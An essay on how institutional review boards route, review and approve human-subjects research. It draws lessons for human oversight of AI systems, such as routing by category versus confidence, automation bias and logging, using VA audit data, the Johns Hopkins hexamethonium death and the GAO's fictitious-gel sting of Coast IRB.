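# Institutional review boards as a model for governing AI-assisted ethical decisions

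## How research ethics committees decide, and where AI enters

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that must approve research on people before it starts. Outside the United States, it is usually called a research ethics committee. Its members read the protocol, the written plan of the study, and decide whether the researchers may go ahead, must change something first, or may not do the study. Universities and hospitals either run their own board or rely on another organization's.

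One experienced IRB member can approve a low-risk study alone, while a riskier one goes to a meeting with a quorum and a vote. Anyone who wants human oversight of an AI system that makes ethical decisions, or helps people make them, has to answer much the same questions: which cases a person must review, how many people must review them, and what reviewers can do if they object. IRBs have followed written rules on these questions for decades.

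### Why the boards exist

The US rules came out of a series of abuses. In the best known, the Public Health Service followed the course of syphilis in poor Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, from 1932 to 1972, and denied them treatment to keep observing them. At Willowbrook, an institution in New York, researchers deliberately infected mentally disabled children with hepatitis. In *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, Gill (2026) quotes a passage from the American Medical Association's ethics journal that traces today's regulations to the response scientists, ethicists and politicians worked out in the 1970s and 1980s. The core of that response was to take the decision about acceptable risk away from the people who want the results.

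The Belmont Report, which a national commission wrote in 1979, heavily influenced the present system, according to the US Department of Health and Human Services page *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects ('Common Rule')*. PolicyRisk, a site that tracks federal rules, lists the report's three principles as respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves whether to take part, and protecting those who can't. Beneficence means minimizing harm and making sure the benefits justify any harm that remains. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits, and at Tuskegee these were very different groups.

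The Common Rule, the federal regulation that governs IRBs and most federally funded research on people, covers what ethical principles leave out, such as how many votes a committee needs. HHS issued it on 18 June 1991 and 15 other agencies adopted identical text, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2024), the government's daily journal of rules. The version now in force took effect in July 2018, though HHS generally leaves studies that began before 21 January 2019 under the old one.

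### One protocol, from submission to decision

Suppose a doctor at a university hospital wants to know whether reminders from a chatbot help people miss fewer doses of their blood-pressure tablets. She has a federal grant and plans to enrol 60 adult patients for three months, store their conversations under their names and compare what they tell the chatbot with pharmacy records.

The first question, before any ethical one, is whether the rules cover the project. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, and the Common Rule covers only research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. The doctor's study qualifies. If the hospital instead offered the same chatbot to all its patients as a service, with no plan to learn anything general from it, the Common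 Rule would not apply. A company that experiments on its own users with its own money can also fall outside the rule. These limits leave a large gap for anyone hoping to use IRBs to govern AI directly.

Next, somebody has to decide which level of review the study gets. That depends mostly on whether the study carries minimal risk, which means that the harm or discomfort researchers expect from it is no more likely and no greater than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. The definition doesn't specify whose daily life sets the standard, and a person with heart failure faces greater daily risks than a healthy student does.

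The lightest track is exempt research. HHS lists eight categories, among them ordinary classroom research, surveys and interviews, some reuse of existing data, evaluations of public benefit programmes, and taste tests. An anonymous questionnaire asking adults whether they would use a medication chatbot would be exempt, but the actual study would not. One category covers "benign behavioral interventions", such as having adults play an online game or solve puzzles under noise, but these must be brief, and three months of daily reminders probably would not qualify. Some exempt studies still need a limited IRB review. For example, if researchers keep survey answers in a form that identifies people, and a leak could harm those people, the board checks only that the plan protects privacy and confidentiality.

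The next type, expedited review, is defined by who conducts it rather than by its speed. The board's chair, or one or more experienced members chosen by the chair, reviews the study instead of the full committee. To qualify, a study must appear on a list that HHS publishes and must involve no more than minimal risk. The list includes research on people's behaviour, so the chatbot study could be reviewed this way. Some entries carry conditions. Oregon State University's *Expedited review* reproduces those for drug studies, which can qualify only if the researchers don't need a special federal application to test the drug. A study of a marketed drug is ineligible if it significantly raises the risks of using the drug. The current rule requires HHS to re-evaluate the list at least every eight years, but the version on its website dates from 1998 and was not written with chatbots in mind.

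A study on the list goes to a single reviewer unless that reviewer finds more than minimal risk. Suppose the doctor adds a feature that lets the chatbot tell patients when to skip a tablet or take two. A wrong answer could lead to a fall or a stroke. The reviewer should conclude that this risk exceeds those of daily life, write down why, and send the protocol to the full board.

### The full board

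HHS requires an IRB to have at least five members with varied backgrounds. At least one member's main concerns must be scientific, and at least one member's must be nonscientific. At least one member must have no tie to the institution, either personally or through immediate family. The regulations don't prohibit one person from serving as both the non-scientist and the outsider. A board that regularly reviews research on people vulnerable to pressure, such as children or prisoners, must consider including someone who knows about these groups and has worked with them. An IRB can also invite outside experts, such as a software engineer for the chatbot, but they can't vote.

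Board members with a conflicting interest in a project may not take part in its review, except to supply information the board asks for. A doctor on the board, for example, can answer questions about her own study but must otherwise stay out of the review.

For a vote to count, a majority of the members must be present, including at least one non-scientist. The unaffiliated member may be absent. Approval requires a majority of those present, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. On the smallest lawful board, three people are enough for a "full committee" vote, and two of them can approve a study. Boards are often larger than this.

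The members do not vote on whether they like the study. To approve it they must find that it meets every one of these conditions:

- The researchers have minimized risks, by sound design and, where possible, by using procedures the patients would undergo anyway.
- The remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits to subjects and the importance of the knowledge.
- The selection of subjects is equitable.
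- The researchers will seek informed consent from each subject, or from someone legally authorized to give it.
- They will document that consent, or the board has properly waived the paperwork.
- Where appropriate, the plan provides for monitoring the data to keep subjects safe.
- Where appropriate, it protects privacy and confidentiality.

If some subjects are likely to be vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, the study must include extra safeguards for them. A study must meet every condition, so a large benefit doesn't excuse a researcher from obtaining consent. The board can waive consent under a separate test. For most research, it must find, among other things, that the study poses minimal risk and that the researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver.

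Under the risk-benefit condition, boards should not count the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks they weigh. Members can therefore ask whether the chatbot might hurt one of the 60 patients, but not whether a successful trial would lead hospitals to replace nurses with chatbots. One reason for the rule is that a committee of five or ten people at one hospital has no special ability to forecast social change. Another is that researchers would otherwise have little defence against a member who disliked where their field was heading. But many worries about AI concern long-range effects, and an AI committee that copied this rule could not weigh them.

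The board then approves the study, requires changes or disapproves it, and notifies the doctor in writing. If it disapproves, it must give its reasons and let her respond in person or in writing. Hospital officials can still block an approved study, but they can't authorize one the board hasn't approved. Because the grant is federal, the research may not begin until the hospital has certified the approval to the funding agency.

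### After approval

Approval covers the study as the protocol describes it. The doctor must report any change, called an amendment, and wait for approval before making it, unless the change is needed to remove an apparent immediate hazard to a patient. A single reviewer can handle minor amendments. The board can suspend or end its approval if she departs from its terms or if patients suffer unexpected serious harm. It can also send someone to watch her obtain consent.

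For studies that need the full board, members also carry out continuing review at intervals that fit the risk, and at least once a year. The 2018 version of the rule no longer requires this by default for three groups of studies: those eligible for expedited review, those that got limited review as a condition of exemption, and those in which researchers are now only analysing data or collecting follow-up results from ordinary care. A board can still require continuing review in these cases, but it must record why.

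This is similar to the rule that expedited reviewers must explain in writing why a listed study carries more than minimal risk. In both cases, the person who wants more scrutiny has to justify it in writing, while HHS requires no written justification from a reviewer who accepts that a listed study carries minimal risk. The extra work is small, but it discourages scrutiny.

Side by side, the tracks look like this:

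| Track | Trigger | Who decides | What they may decide | Record kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | The study fits a listed category | The rule names nobody; many institutions have staff check | Whether the study qualifies | No general requirement in the rule |
| Exempt with limited IRB review | Certain studies that keep identifiable answers, or that store or reuse identifiable data under broad consent | The chair or an experienced member, or the full board | A single reviewer may approve or require changes, but not disapprove | The proposal and correspondence |
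| Expedited | The study is on the HHS list and carries no more than minimal risk, or the change to an approved study is minor | The chair, or one or more experienced members the chair picks | Approve, require changes or refer to the full board, but not disapprove | The proposal, consent form and correspondence; a way of telling all members about approvals; a written reason if a listed study exceeds minimal risk |
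| Full board | Other non-exempt research, and anything a reviewer refers upward | A majority of those present at a meeting with a quorum | Approve, require changes or disapprove | Minutes with attendance, votes for, against and abstaining, reasons for changes or refusal, and a summary of disputed points |

HHS plans to move more studies toward the top of this table. The Association of Public and Land-grant Universities (APLU) lists a proposed rule on exemptions and IRB oversight in its *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026). HHS promises "a more risk-based application" of the protections. Gill quotes this wording and objects that the change would serve the people who run experiments at the expense of vulnerable subjects. On the Israeli science site Hayadan, בליזובסקי (2026) reported in *ממשל טראמפ מתכנן הקלות בפיקוח על מחקרים בבני אדם* that the plan would widen the exemptions, clarify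 "undue influence" and make trivial protocol changes easier. According to the article, HHS acknowledges that some studies would get less oversight and that institutions might apply the rules differently. As of early October 2026 there was no full text of the new exemptions, so it is too soon to know which studies would move.

### Why one reviewer cannot refuse

An expedited reviewer can approve the reminder-only version of the chatbot study alone, but rejecting it requires a quorum. This seems backwards for a system meant to protect research subjects, since a wrong approval can hurt a patient, while a wrong refusal mostly wastes a researcher's time.

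The HHS regulation doesn't explain why a lone reviewer in expedited review can approve a protocol but not reject it, but the rule is sensible. The reviewer never has to approve. She can require changes, or send the protocol to the full board and argue against it there. Only the full board can reject it, with a non-scientist present and colleagues who can tell her if she is being unreasonable. A wrong approval in expedited review should do little harm, because only minimal-risk studies are supposed to qualify.

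That last point holds only if the study was assigned to the right review track. When someone classifies a dangerous study as minimal-risk, a single reviewer approves it, and the other board members learn of it afterwards from a list of approvals. The safety of the light track therefore depends at least as much on how well boards sort studies as on how carefully the reviewer reads them.

It would be a mistake to carry the rule over to AI by letting one checker approve but requiring a group to refuse. The bar on refusal by a single reviewer protects the applicant, who in an IRB's case is the researcher, while a wrong approval harms the research subjects. In many decisions that organizations now hand to software, such as whether a person gets a welfare payment, a wrong refusal harms the person affected. Someone designing AI oversight has to work out who the applicant is and who else could get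 hurt before choosing which answer should need more people.

### Three places for AI

The Common Rule's sections on membership, procedure and approval do not mention AI. AI can have three distinct roles in ethics review, and arguments about the subject often shift from one to another.

AI can be the *subject of the research* under review, as in the chatbot study. The board then does its usual job on unfamiliar material, and the difficulties are mostly of scope and expertise. Much AI research uses existing data and involves no contact with patients. Reuse of identifiable information is exempt if the information is publicly available, and it can also be exempt if researchers record the information so that nobody can readily tell whose it is. The meaning of "readily" changes as software gets better at matching records, and HHS has agencies re-examine what makes information identifiable at least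 every four years.

AI might help reviewers by summarizing a long protocol, checking it against the regulation or suggesting a review track. The closest role in the existing rules is the invited expert, who informs the members but doesn't vote. The analogy is imperfect because members can question an expert about a single study, while a tool that reads every protocol continually influences what the board notices.

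AI can also be a *system whose own ethical judgements need oversight*. A program that ranks patients for a scarce treatment makes such judgements, even if its designers don't call them ethical, and so does a chatbot that chooses how to answer someone who mentions suicide. These systems may operate without a study or protocol, and they make far too many decisions for a committee to discuss, which leaves two broad options. A committee can review the system once before use and then review changes to it, much as an IRB handles a study and its amendments. Some universities, companies and hospitals have set up AI review boards to do something like this. Alternatively, a person can check individual outputs.

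Checking an AI system's outputs is usually called having a human in the loop, which means that a person must approve, or can correct, an output before it takes effect. Requiring approval is the stricter safeguard, because an output that nobody reviews never takes effect. If a person can only correct outputs, they go through unless she steps in. IRBs require approval, so a study cannot start until the board grants it.

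Either pattern can fail through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A person who clicks "approve" four hundred times a day is formally in the loop, but how much her review improves the decisions has to be measured.

### An example: a tool that flags consent problems

Suppose a hospital's IRB starts using an AI tool that reads consent forms, as a modest aid to its reviewers. The Common Rule lists what a form must contain, including foreseeable risks, alternatives to taking part, whom to contact after an injury, and a statement that participation is voluntary. It also bans wording that makes subjects appear to give up their legal rights. The tool could check much of this line by line.

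The tool correctly flags two problems in the chatbot study's form. The form gives no contact for injuries, and one sentence has patients accept that the hospital is not responsible for what the chatbot tells them. The tool misses that the form calls the chatbot "your care assistant" throughout, which could easily lead a patient to believe that a nurse reads the messages. A member who read the form before seeing the flags might have caught this, but one who started with the flags, fixed those two items and moved on would probably miss it, an ordinary example of automation bias.

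Committee procedure suggests that the board should first settle how forms are routed, before it switches the tool on. If a form with no flags goes to one reviewer and a form with flags goes to several, the tool's output determines who reviews what. Its misses then matter much more than its false alarms, because a false alarm takes two minutes of a member's time, while a miss sends a bad form to a single reviewer with no flags on it.

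The board could let the tool flag problems in a form but never certify that the form is sound, so a result with no flags would count as no information. An expedited reviewer has the reverse powers and can approve research but not reject it, because she has read the whole protocol and answers to her colleagues for her approval. The tool does neither. The board might also have its non-scientist member read the form before seeing the flags, since that member is often best placed to notice that an ordinary patient would misread it.

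A problem similar to a conflict of interest arises if the doctor drafted her consent form with the same AI model that the board uses to check it. The model is then in effect reviewing its own work, and it may well miss whatever it missed when drafting. The board could ask researchers which model they used.

IRB practices for records and amendments are easier to apply to an AI tool. IRB minutes show who attended, how many members voted each way and why the board required changes. The equivalent for the tool is a log of each flag, what the member did about it and the reason for any override. Because that log can't show what the tool missed, the record also needs a regular sample of forms on which it found nothing. When the vendor updates the model, the board has a different tool from the one it tested. An IRB would treat that as an amendment and want to review it before anyone used it. Software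 suppliers often install updates without asking, so the board would need a contract that gives it the right to review them first.

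## Ten Veterans Affairs boards: sorting studies between one reviewer and the full board

Until 2020, nobody had systematically tested whether boards send studies to the right level of review. Hall, Feske and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Quality and Performance of Institutional Review Boards*, checked this at ten boards of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs the country's largest integrated health care system. They took 313 approved protocols from 2010 and 2011 and reassessed which level of review each one needed, using decision charts from the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the HHS office that oversees IRBs. The charts, which OHRP (2016) also published as plain text, consist of a series of questions, starting with whether an activity counts as research on people.

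| Track the board used | Protocols | Agreement with the charts | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full board | 140 | 97.8% | 3 |
| Expedited | 113 | 93.8% | 7 |
| Exempt | 60 | 75% | 15 |

The three mismatched protocols at the full board must have received too much review, since no level is higher. The seven mismatched expedited protocols could have received too much or too little. Most of the errors among the exempt protocols were the dangerous kind, too little review. Ten of the 60 needed IRB review and hadn't had it. Six of those should have gone to an expedited reviewer and four to the full board. The other five misclassified exempt protocols were presumably projects that didn't count as research on people. Hall and colleagues note that running a study that needs IRB review without approval is serious noncompliance, and conclude that exempt protocols need more scrutiny.

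Sixty protocols is a small sample, and the true share of wrongly exempted studies could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 28%. Still, it makes sense that errors would collect in the exempt track, because a study wrongly called exempt may have no second reader, while the full board can notice when a study has been sent to it by mistake.

Two of the ten boards had a policy of not using expedited review. HHS allows the expedited procedure but doesn't require it, so a board that sends every study to a full meeting always complies. The federal charts are therefore a poor measure of excess caution.

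The VA's routine audits found far fewer problems in the same period. Tsan and Puglisi (2023), in *Protecting human subjects participating in research*, report that auditors reviewed 9,909 protocols from 2010 to 2012 and found four studies that had run without the required approval. From 2013 to 2021 they found none. Hall and colleagues found ten such studies among 60. Most likely, the auditors accepted the label "exempt", while Hall and colleagues classified each study again from scratch. An organization that only checks whether each case followed its assigned track will probably conclude that it sorts cases correctly.

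Even a perfect score on the charts would be weak evidence that the reviews were good, because a full board can meet with a quorum and still miss the most important risk. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Institutional Review Board Assessment*, warns that measures of compliance can turn into checklists "that do not reflect actual substantive review". The sample also leaves out every study that a board rejected or a researcher abandoned, so we can't tell from it whether boards sorted those any better.

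### How long each track took

The lighter review tracks at the ten VA boards saved less time than one might expect. Review took 112 days on average across a sample of 277 protocols. Expedited reviews finished about 44 days sooner than full-board reviews, but exempt studies took roughly as long as full-board ones. The delay came from a separate review by another VA body, the Research and Development Committee. Excluding that committee's time, exempt studies were 21 days faster than full-board studies.

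Review time depended more on which board a researcher had than on whether the study went to one reviewer or the full board. After adjusting for the level of review, the slowest board took about 100 days longer than the fastest.

Records of 103 protocols submitted at one large urban VA hospital between June 2009 and May 2011 give a better idea of where the time went. The median time was 82 days for exempt studies, 85 for expedited ones and 131 for those that went to the full board. But the slowest expedited review took 631 days, more than twice the 296 days of the slowest full-board review. Researchers' slow responses to the board's requests for changes caused 80% of the extreme delays. One reviewer and one researcher can exchange messages indefinitely because they don't have the rough deadline that a full board's meeting date provides.

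Some boards are now much faster. Boston University's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* reports median times for the third quarter of 2026 of 22 days for full-board review, 5 for expedited review and 7 for exempt studies. Three quarters of expedited reviews took 11 days or less, close to the 13 days reported for the first quarter, and the slowest took 108. The IRB office had each expedited study for at most 40 days in total, but one researcher kept one for 101 days.

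Oddly, exempt studies took longer than expedited ones. The University of Pennsylvania's *IRB Submission Metrics* (2023) shows the same pattern in all seven years it covers. In 2021–22, exempt studies there took an average of 9.2 business days and expedited ones 6.3. Somebody still has to read an application to establish that it needs no review, and the application has to wait its turn like any other.

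*Why Do Expedited Reviews Take So Long* (Ryan, 2024) compares eight large universities. Median review times ranged from 16 to 57 days for expedited studies and from 38 to 97 days for full-board ones. One university took 22 days for expedited studies and 97 for full-board ones, while another took 55 and 54, so expedited review saved no time there.

These figures are hard to compare across institutions. Boston University measures from the day a researcher submits a study, Ryan's universities measure from the end of a preliminary screening, and the University of Pennsylvania counts business days. Rosenfeld points out that no accepted standard exists for when to start, and no correction for how complex a board's studies are. A board that reviews tests of new cancer drugs should take longer than one that mostly reviews surveys.

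### Why one reviewer can be as slow as a committee

Ryan, who has directed the IRBs of the University of Pittsburgh and the University of California, San Francisco, blames habit for much of the delay. Reviewers treat a minimal-risk study as if it were going to the full board. Researchers fill in the same long application form for every study, and most of what they write is irrelevant if the study is simple. Reviewers and researchers rarely phone each other. The reviewer sends a query, the researcher answers when convenient, the reviewer finds the answer inadequate, and several weeks pass.

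Other offices add delays that no IRB controls. *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* (Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues, 2017) examined 807 clinical trials on five University of California campuses. At two campuses, half the trials needed three or more additional reviews, on matters such as biosafety and billing, and the median approval time was 85 days. At the other three, only 15% of trials needed that many, and the median was 58 days. Boards whose staff each handled more protocols were also slower. These trials all went to committees, but an expedited study that needs a biosafety review would also have to wait for it.

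To speed up review, Ryan proposes that the reviewer list every problem at once, book a video call within three days, and watch the researcher fix the application during the call. He thinks boards could approve 80% of expedited studies within a week this way. His best evidence comes from full-board review. One board had researchers correct their applications in a nearby room while it was still meeting, then voted on the corrected versions the same day. Its average review time fell from 63 days to 18.8, which is about as fast as the quickest expedited tracks among his eight universities. Much of the delay in review therefore seems to come from waiting between messages, which using fewer reviewers doesn't reduce.

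Ryan also tells reviewers not to "obsess", arguing that a rapid review can't compromise safety if the study carries minimal risk. That is reasonable if the study has been correctly classified as minimal risk. But he accepts that a reviewer may never detect false information in an application, and suggests that approval letters state that the decision relies on what the researcher provided. The choice between one reviewer and the full board relies on the same information, so a researcher who describes a risky procedure blandly, whether on purpose or not, may get the lighter review.

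### More studies in the lightest track

The exempt track has grown a lot since Hall and colleagues' sample. Tsan (2025), in *Impact of the Revised Common Rule on Enhancing Human Research Subject Protections*, reports that the exempt share of active VA protocols rose from 6.1% in 2016 to 21.9% (3,170 studies) in 2024, after the 2018 version of the Common Rule widened the exemptions. If one in six of those studies were still in the wrong track, more than 500 would need a review they haven't had. The categories have changed since 2010 and the real number may be much lower, but repeating the 2020 check would be well worth doing.

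Tsan argues that the new rule weakened protection. Between 2016 and 2024, the share of consent documents that were missing or unsigned rose from 0.03% to 0.12%, and the share of missing privacy authorizations rose from 0.56% to 0.85%. Slightly more researchers kept working after their approval lapsed. Serious unexpected harms from research showed no clear trend.

I would not put much weight on the rise in missing consent.

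According to Tsan and Puglisi, 2016 was the best year on record, and the rate in 2012, long before the new rule, was 0.36%. There is also no comparison group, and the pandemic falls in the middle of the period. But the figures aren't reassuring either, because they come from the same audits that seem to have missed the misrouted studies of 2010 and 2011.

### Two ways to route a case wrongly

A board can sort studies wrongly by sending a harmless one to the full board or a risky one to light review. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe both errors. Some boards may overestimate risk, hold slow, unnecessary full-board reviews, and demand changes that damage the science without protecting anyone, although the evidence for this is only anecdotal. A few boards hardly ever hold a full review, which suggests that they underestimate risk.

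Boards also disagree about identical studies. In *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval in the Implementation of an Improvement*, Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013) followed one project through 14 boards. Twelve used expedited review and two held a full meeting. *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials* describes an older survey of 68 hospitals that considered the same protocol. Most chose expedited review, some called the study exempt, and 17% sent it to the full board. At least some of these boards must have given it too little or too much review.

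AI oversight needs the same kind of sorting whenever there are too many cases for people to examine each one closely. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases carry more than minimal risk. That proportion is realistic for research. At VCU, a public university in Virginia, about 10% of active studies were in the full-board track in July 2018. A clerk, a web form or an AI tool that proposes a review level could do the sorting. Suppose it catches 95% of the serious cases and wrongly escalates 20% of the other 900.

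The full board then hears 95 serious cases and 180 harmless ones, 275 in all. Five serious cases get light review, along with 720 harmless ones. The organization can make the router escalate more or fewer cases by changing its threshold. The first, third and fourth rows below use invented but plausible error rates.

| Threshold | Serious cases caught | Serious cases missed | Harmless cases escalated | Cases for the full board |
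|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very cautious | 99 | 1 | 360 | 459 |
| As in the example | 95 | 5 | 180 | 275 |
| Moderate | 90 | 10 | 90 | 180 |
| Relaxed | 80 | 20 | 45 | 125 |

Moving from the relaxed to the moderate setting catches ten more serious cases and adds 55 hearings, or 5.5 per case. Moving from the example setting to the very cautious one catches four more and adds 184 hearings, or 46 per case. Whether the extra hearings are worth holding depends on the harm a missed case would do. Holding 46 hearings is well worth it to prevent a death, but not to prevent a badly worded email.

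The table also doesn't account for the board reviewing less well as its caseload grows. With three hours of meetings a month, 275 cases a year get about eight minutes each, and 459 get less than five. Suppose the board spots the problem in 90% of serious cases at the slower pace and 85% at the faster one. It then stops about 86 serious cases with the example's threshold and 84 with the very cautious one, so the extra caution in routing makes the whole system slightly worse.

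Whoever sets the threshold therefore holds much of the committee's power. In the example, the router keeps 725 of the 1,000 cases away from the full board. Even conscientious, well-qualified members may never know what they missed. The VA's *Guidance on exempt research determination* (2014) provided a modest safeguard by requiring the record of each exemption to include who made the decision and which category applied. Auditors could check that record. An AI router's log could hold the same information, plus the model version and the threshold in force that day.

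Checking the log by sampling is hard when serious cases are rare. If there were five among 725, a random sample of 50 would contain none of them about seven times in ten. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, an auditor would have to reread nearly half the files. Hall and colleagues could find a problem from only 60 protocols because the error rate was so high. Auditing a router with a low error rate requires a much larger sample, or one concentrated on the kinds of case where a miss would do the most damage.

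### Listed categories and an AI's own confidence

IRBs sort studies mostly by published category, so a researcher can read the category descriptions beforehand and argue about them afterwards. Many AI systems could instead sort cases by confidence, handling a case alone when their confidence is high and passing it to a person otherwise.

Suppose the blood-pressure chatbot from earlier can refer questions to a nurse. Under a category rule, she gets every question about changing a dose. Under a confidence rule, she gets only the questions on which the chatbot's confidence is low. A patient who forgot yesterday's tablet asks whether to take two today, and the chatbot answers yes with 98% confidence. Under the confidence rule, the nurse never sees this question. Even if the 98% is accurate, about 20 in 1,000 such answers would be wrong, and some of those patients could faint or fall.

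Confidence is at best an estimate of how likely an answer is to be right, while the minimal-risk test also accounts for how bad the harm would be. A confidence rule can therefore send the nurse a trivial question because confidence is low, and let the chatbot answer a dangerous one because confidence is high. If the chatbot has misunderstood the patient, the same misunderstanding may well make its confidence too high, so the router fails in the cases where the answer is wrong.

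Categories also have weaknesses. A list can't cover situations its writers didn't imagine, and people can read the same categories differently, as they did at the 14 boards and the 68 hospitals. A confidence score can pick out a strange case that fits no category, or one that looks routine on paper but contains conflicting information.

The two rules work better together if the confidence rule can only add to the questions a person reviews. Every dose question would go to the nurse however high the chatbot's confidence, and so would any other question where its confidence fell below the threshold. The nurse would get more questions than under either rule alone, so the hospital would have to keep the list of categories short enough for her to read each question properly. Changes to the list or the threshold should need the committee's approval, like an amendment to a study, because a small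 adjustment to either can remove hundreds of cases from human review.

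## Johns Hopkins and Coast: two approvals that failed

A study can be assigned to the right review track and still not get the review that track is supposed to provide. At Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, a few members did most of the reviewing and the full boards approved their decisions in bulk, until a volunteer died in 2001. In 2008, all seven members who voted at Coast IRB, a commercial board in Colorado, approved a study whose product, sponsor and lead researcher did not exist.

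### The hexamethonium study

The Hopkins researchers were studying how a deep breath relaxes the airways. They had healthy volunteers inhale hexamethonium, an old blood-pressure drug, and planned to monitor how their lungs responded. The third volunteer was Ellen Roche, a 24-year-old technician at the university's asthma and allergy centre. According to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2002), the student newspaper, she soon developed a cough, entered intensive care five days after inhaling the drug, and died on 2 June 2001. Some later papers date her death to 1998, but the board didn't consider the study until September 2000.

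The researchers had a warning when the first volunteer developed a cough, shortness of breath and reduced lung function that lasted eight days. The Office for Human Research Protections (2001), or OHRP, found that they did not report this promptly and gave the drug to others before the symptoms cleared up. According to OHRP's letter to the university, dated 19 July, the researchers had bought the hexamethonium from a chemical supplier, and its label restricted it to laboratory use and ruled out use as a drug. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, had never approved it for inhaling. The board didn't know about the label and had no data on what the inhaled drug did to animals. It approved a consent form that called hexamethonium a "medication" and did not mention lung damage.

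OHRP thought the link to lung damage was easy to find in recent textbooks and through routine searches of MEDLINE, the main database of medical papers. Testing Treatments' *Could checking the evidence first have prevented a death?* quotes a more sympathetic account, in which the lead researcher, Alkis Togias, made "a good-faith effort" but relied on a limited number of sources. One was PubMed, a search service that then went back only to 1966, and the early reports of lung damage dated from the 1950s. PubMed mostly searches MEDLINE, so the two accounts are hard to reconcile, unless the choice of search terms explains the difference.

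The board ran no search of its own. Hopkins officials told OHRP that the board had relied on a researcher it knew to be experienced. His lawyer told the FDA that the researcher had relied on the board to tell him whether he needed the agency's permission.

*How Johns Hopkins University Medical Institutions responded* (2001) gives one reason why neither thought permission was necessary, which is that the study examined basic physiology and did not test hexamethonium as a treatment. That might excuse the missing application, but it does not show that the drug was safe to inhale. The university's own investigators conceded that the board had lacked adequate evidence of safety. *Consent form blamed in fatality at Johns Hopkins* (2001) reports that they also concluded the board should not have approved the consent form.

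### Questions that never reached the researcher

When the FDA (2001) inspected the Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center board that had approved the study, it found in the files that several members had raised doubts. Two had asked in writing about hexamethonium's status with the FDA. Another had asked when the drug was made and how its strength would be determined if it was old. A fourth had asked what the usual dose was and why the researchers had chosen theirs. There was no record that anyone had sent these questions to the researchers. Six members had noted that they never received the consent form.

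The board's intended procedure was reasonable. Members sent in written comments, a subcommittee reviewed them, and the chair was supposed to forward any significant questions to the researcher before the full meeting. But the chair forwarded only some of them, and the full board approved everything the subcommittee had cleared in a single vote at the end of the meeting. In January 2000 it approved 41 items this way, including new protocols, renewals and amendments. A separate FDA (2001) inspection found the same practice at the medical school's board, which approved 26 protocols in one vote in December 2000 after discussing only three. One of the other 23 had a consent form that a reviewer from the pharmacy committee still considered too technical, but the reviewer was absent that day and nobody else raised the concern.

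OHRP concluded that most protocols at Hopkins were "neither individually presented nor discussed" at a full meeting. It suspended all of Hopkins's federally funded research on people, about 2,400 protocols by the News-Letter's count.

Hopkins disagreed, and described its subcommittee work as triage that identified every relevant issue before the meeting. In a second letter, three days after the first, the Office for Human Research Protections (2001) partly lifted the suspension but rejected this defence. It objected to Hopkins using subcommittees to "preempt" the full board, not to subcommittees as such. A subcommittee can make a meeting more useful by collecting members' questions and getting them answered, but it takes over the board's job when the board adopts its conclusions unread.

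In the same letter, OHRP admits that it had not spotted this in the university's written policies, or in a report Hopkins had sent it seven months earlier. It found the problem only through a three-day visit, with interviews and tapes of meetings. An organization that oversees AI through a log of human approvals has a similar difficulty, because an approval looks the same in the log whether or not anyone read the case.

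Holding proper meetings didn't solve the problem straight away. In October the Office for Human Research Protections (2001) praised the Bayview board's recent reviews but listed new failures at the medical school. At one meeting, members approved a study even though a researcher had told them they didn't have the whole protocol. One member thought the consent form was inaccurate but "not worth holding up the study to fix". Another board approved cancer trials with no cancer specialist present, although its chair said it would be good to have one. These boards were meeting almost daily to work through the suspended studies, and the rush probably made things worse.

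### The invented gel

Seven years later, in 2008, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested three commercial boards by sending them a fictitious study. Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, describes how investigators with no medical expertise assembled the protocol from material on the Internet. In the proposed study, surgeons would leave a gel inside women's bodies after operations to help them heal. The gel matched several of the FDA's published examples of high-risk devices, but the investigators falsely stated that the FDA had already cleared it for sale. They also forged a CV and a medical licence for the lead researcher. They chose the three boards because these seemed to require less initial paperwork than others.

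The boards' names became public at a hearing in March 2009. The transcript, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012), also shows how each board reached its decision.

| Board | Who decided | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | Full board, 7–0 | Mainly the consent form, which it wanted at a fifth-grade reading level | Approved |
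| Fox | Staff, before any vote | Sterility, and the results of the animal tests that the protocol mentioned | Not sent to the board |
| Argus | Full board, unanimous | The gel's maker, where the surgery would happen, who would take tissue samples | Rejected |

Coast's board recorded in its minutes that the gel was "probably very safe" and needed no risk assessment, because the FDA had cleared it. A quick search of the FDA's public database would have shown no such clearance. Coast's main medical reviewer questioned the claim. According to Bart Stupak, who chaired the hearing, nobody followed up, and the reviewer told his colleagues he would recommend approval either way. The board's chair relied on the reviewer's recommendation and voted yes without reading the full protocol.

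Stupak also said that his committee wrote to Coast about the study months after the approval. According to the chief executive, the company then took seconds to determine that the device wasn't real and four or five hours to establish that the whole submission was a sham.

None of the three boards questioned the forged CV or licence. Fox and Argus took the file at face value and refused approval because it contained no evidence that the gel was safe, which a careful reader can notice from the file alone.

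Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, told the hearing that his company was the victim of a sophisticated and illegal fraud. He produced a toxicologists' report, which Coast had received the day before, that found no scientific basis for calling the gel unsafe. It concerned a gel with 2.5% of the active ingredient, and Dueber could not say what the other 97.5% was. He argued more convincingly that Coast had never had a fraudulent submission, since companies have no economic reason to send one. Applied Clinical Trials' *Coast IRB Tells Congressional Committee Sting Operation Was Illegal and Harmful* (2009) carries a press release with the same argument.

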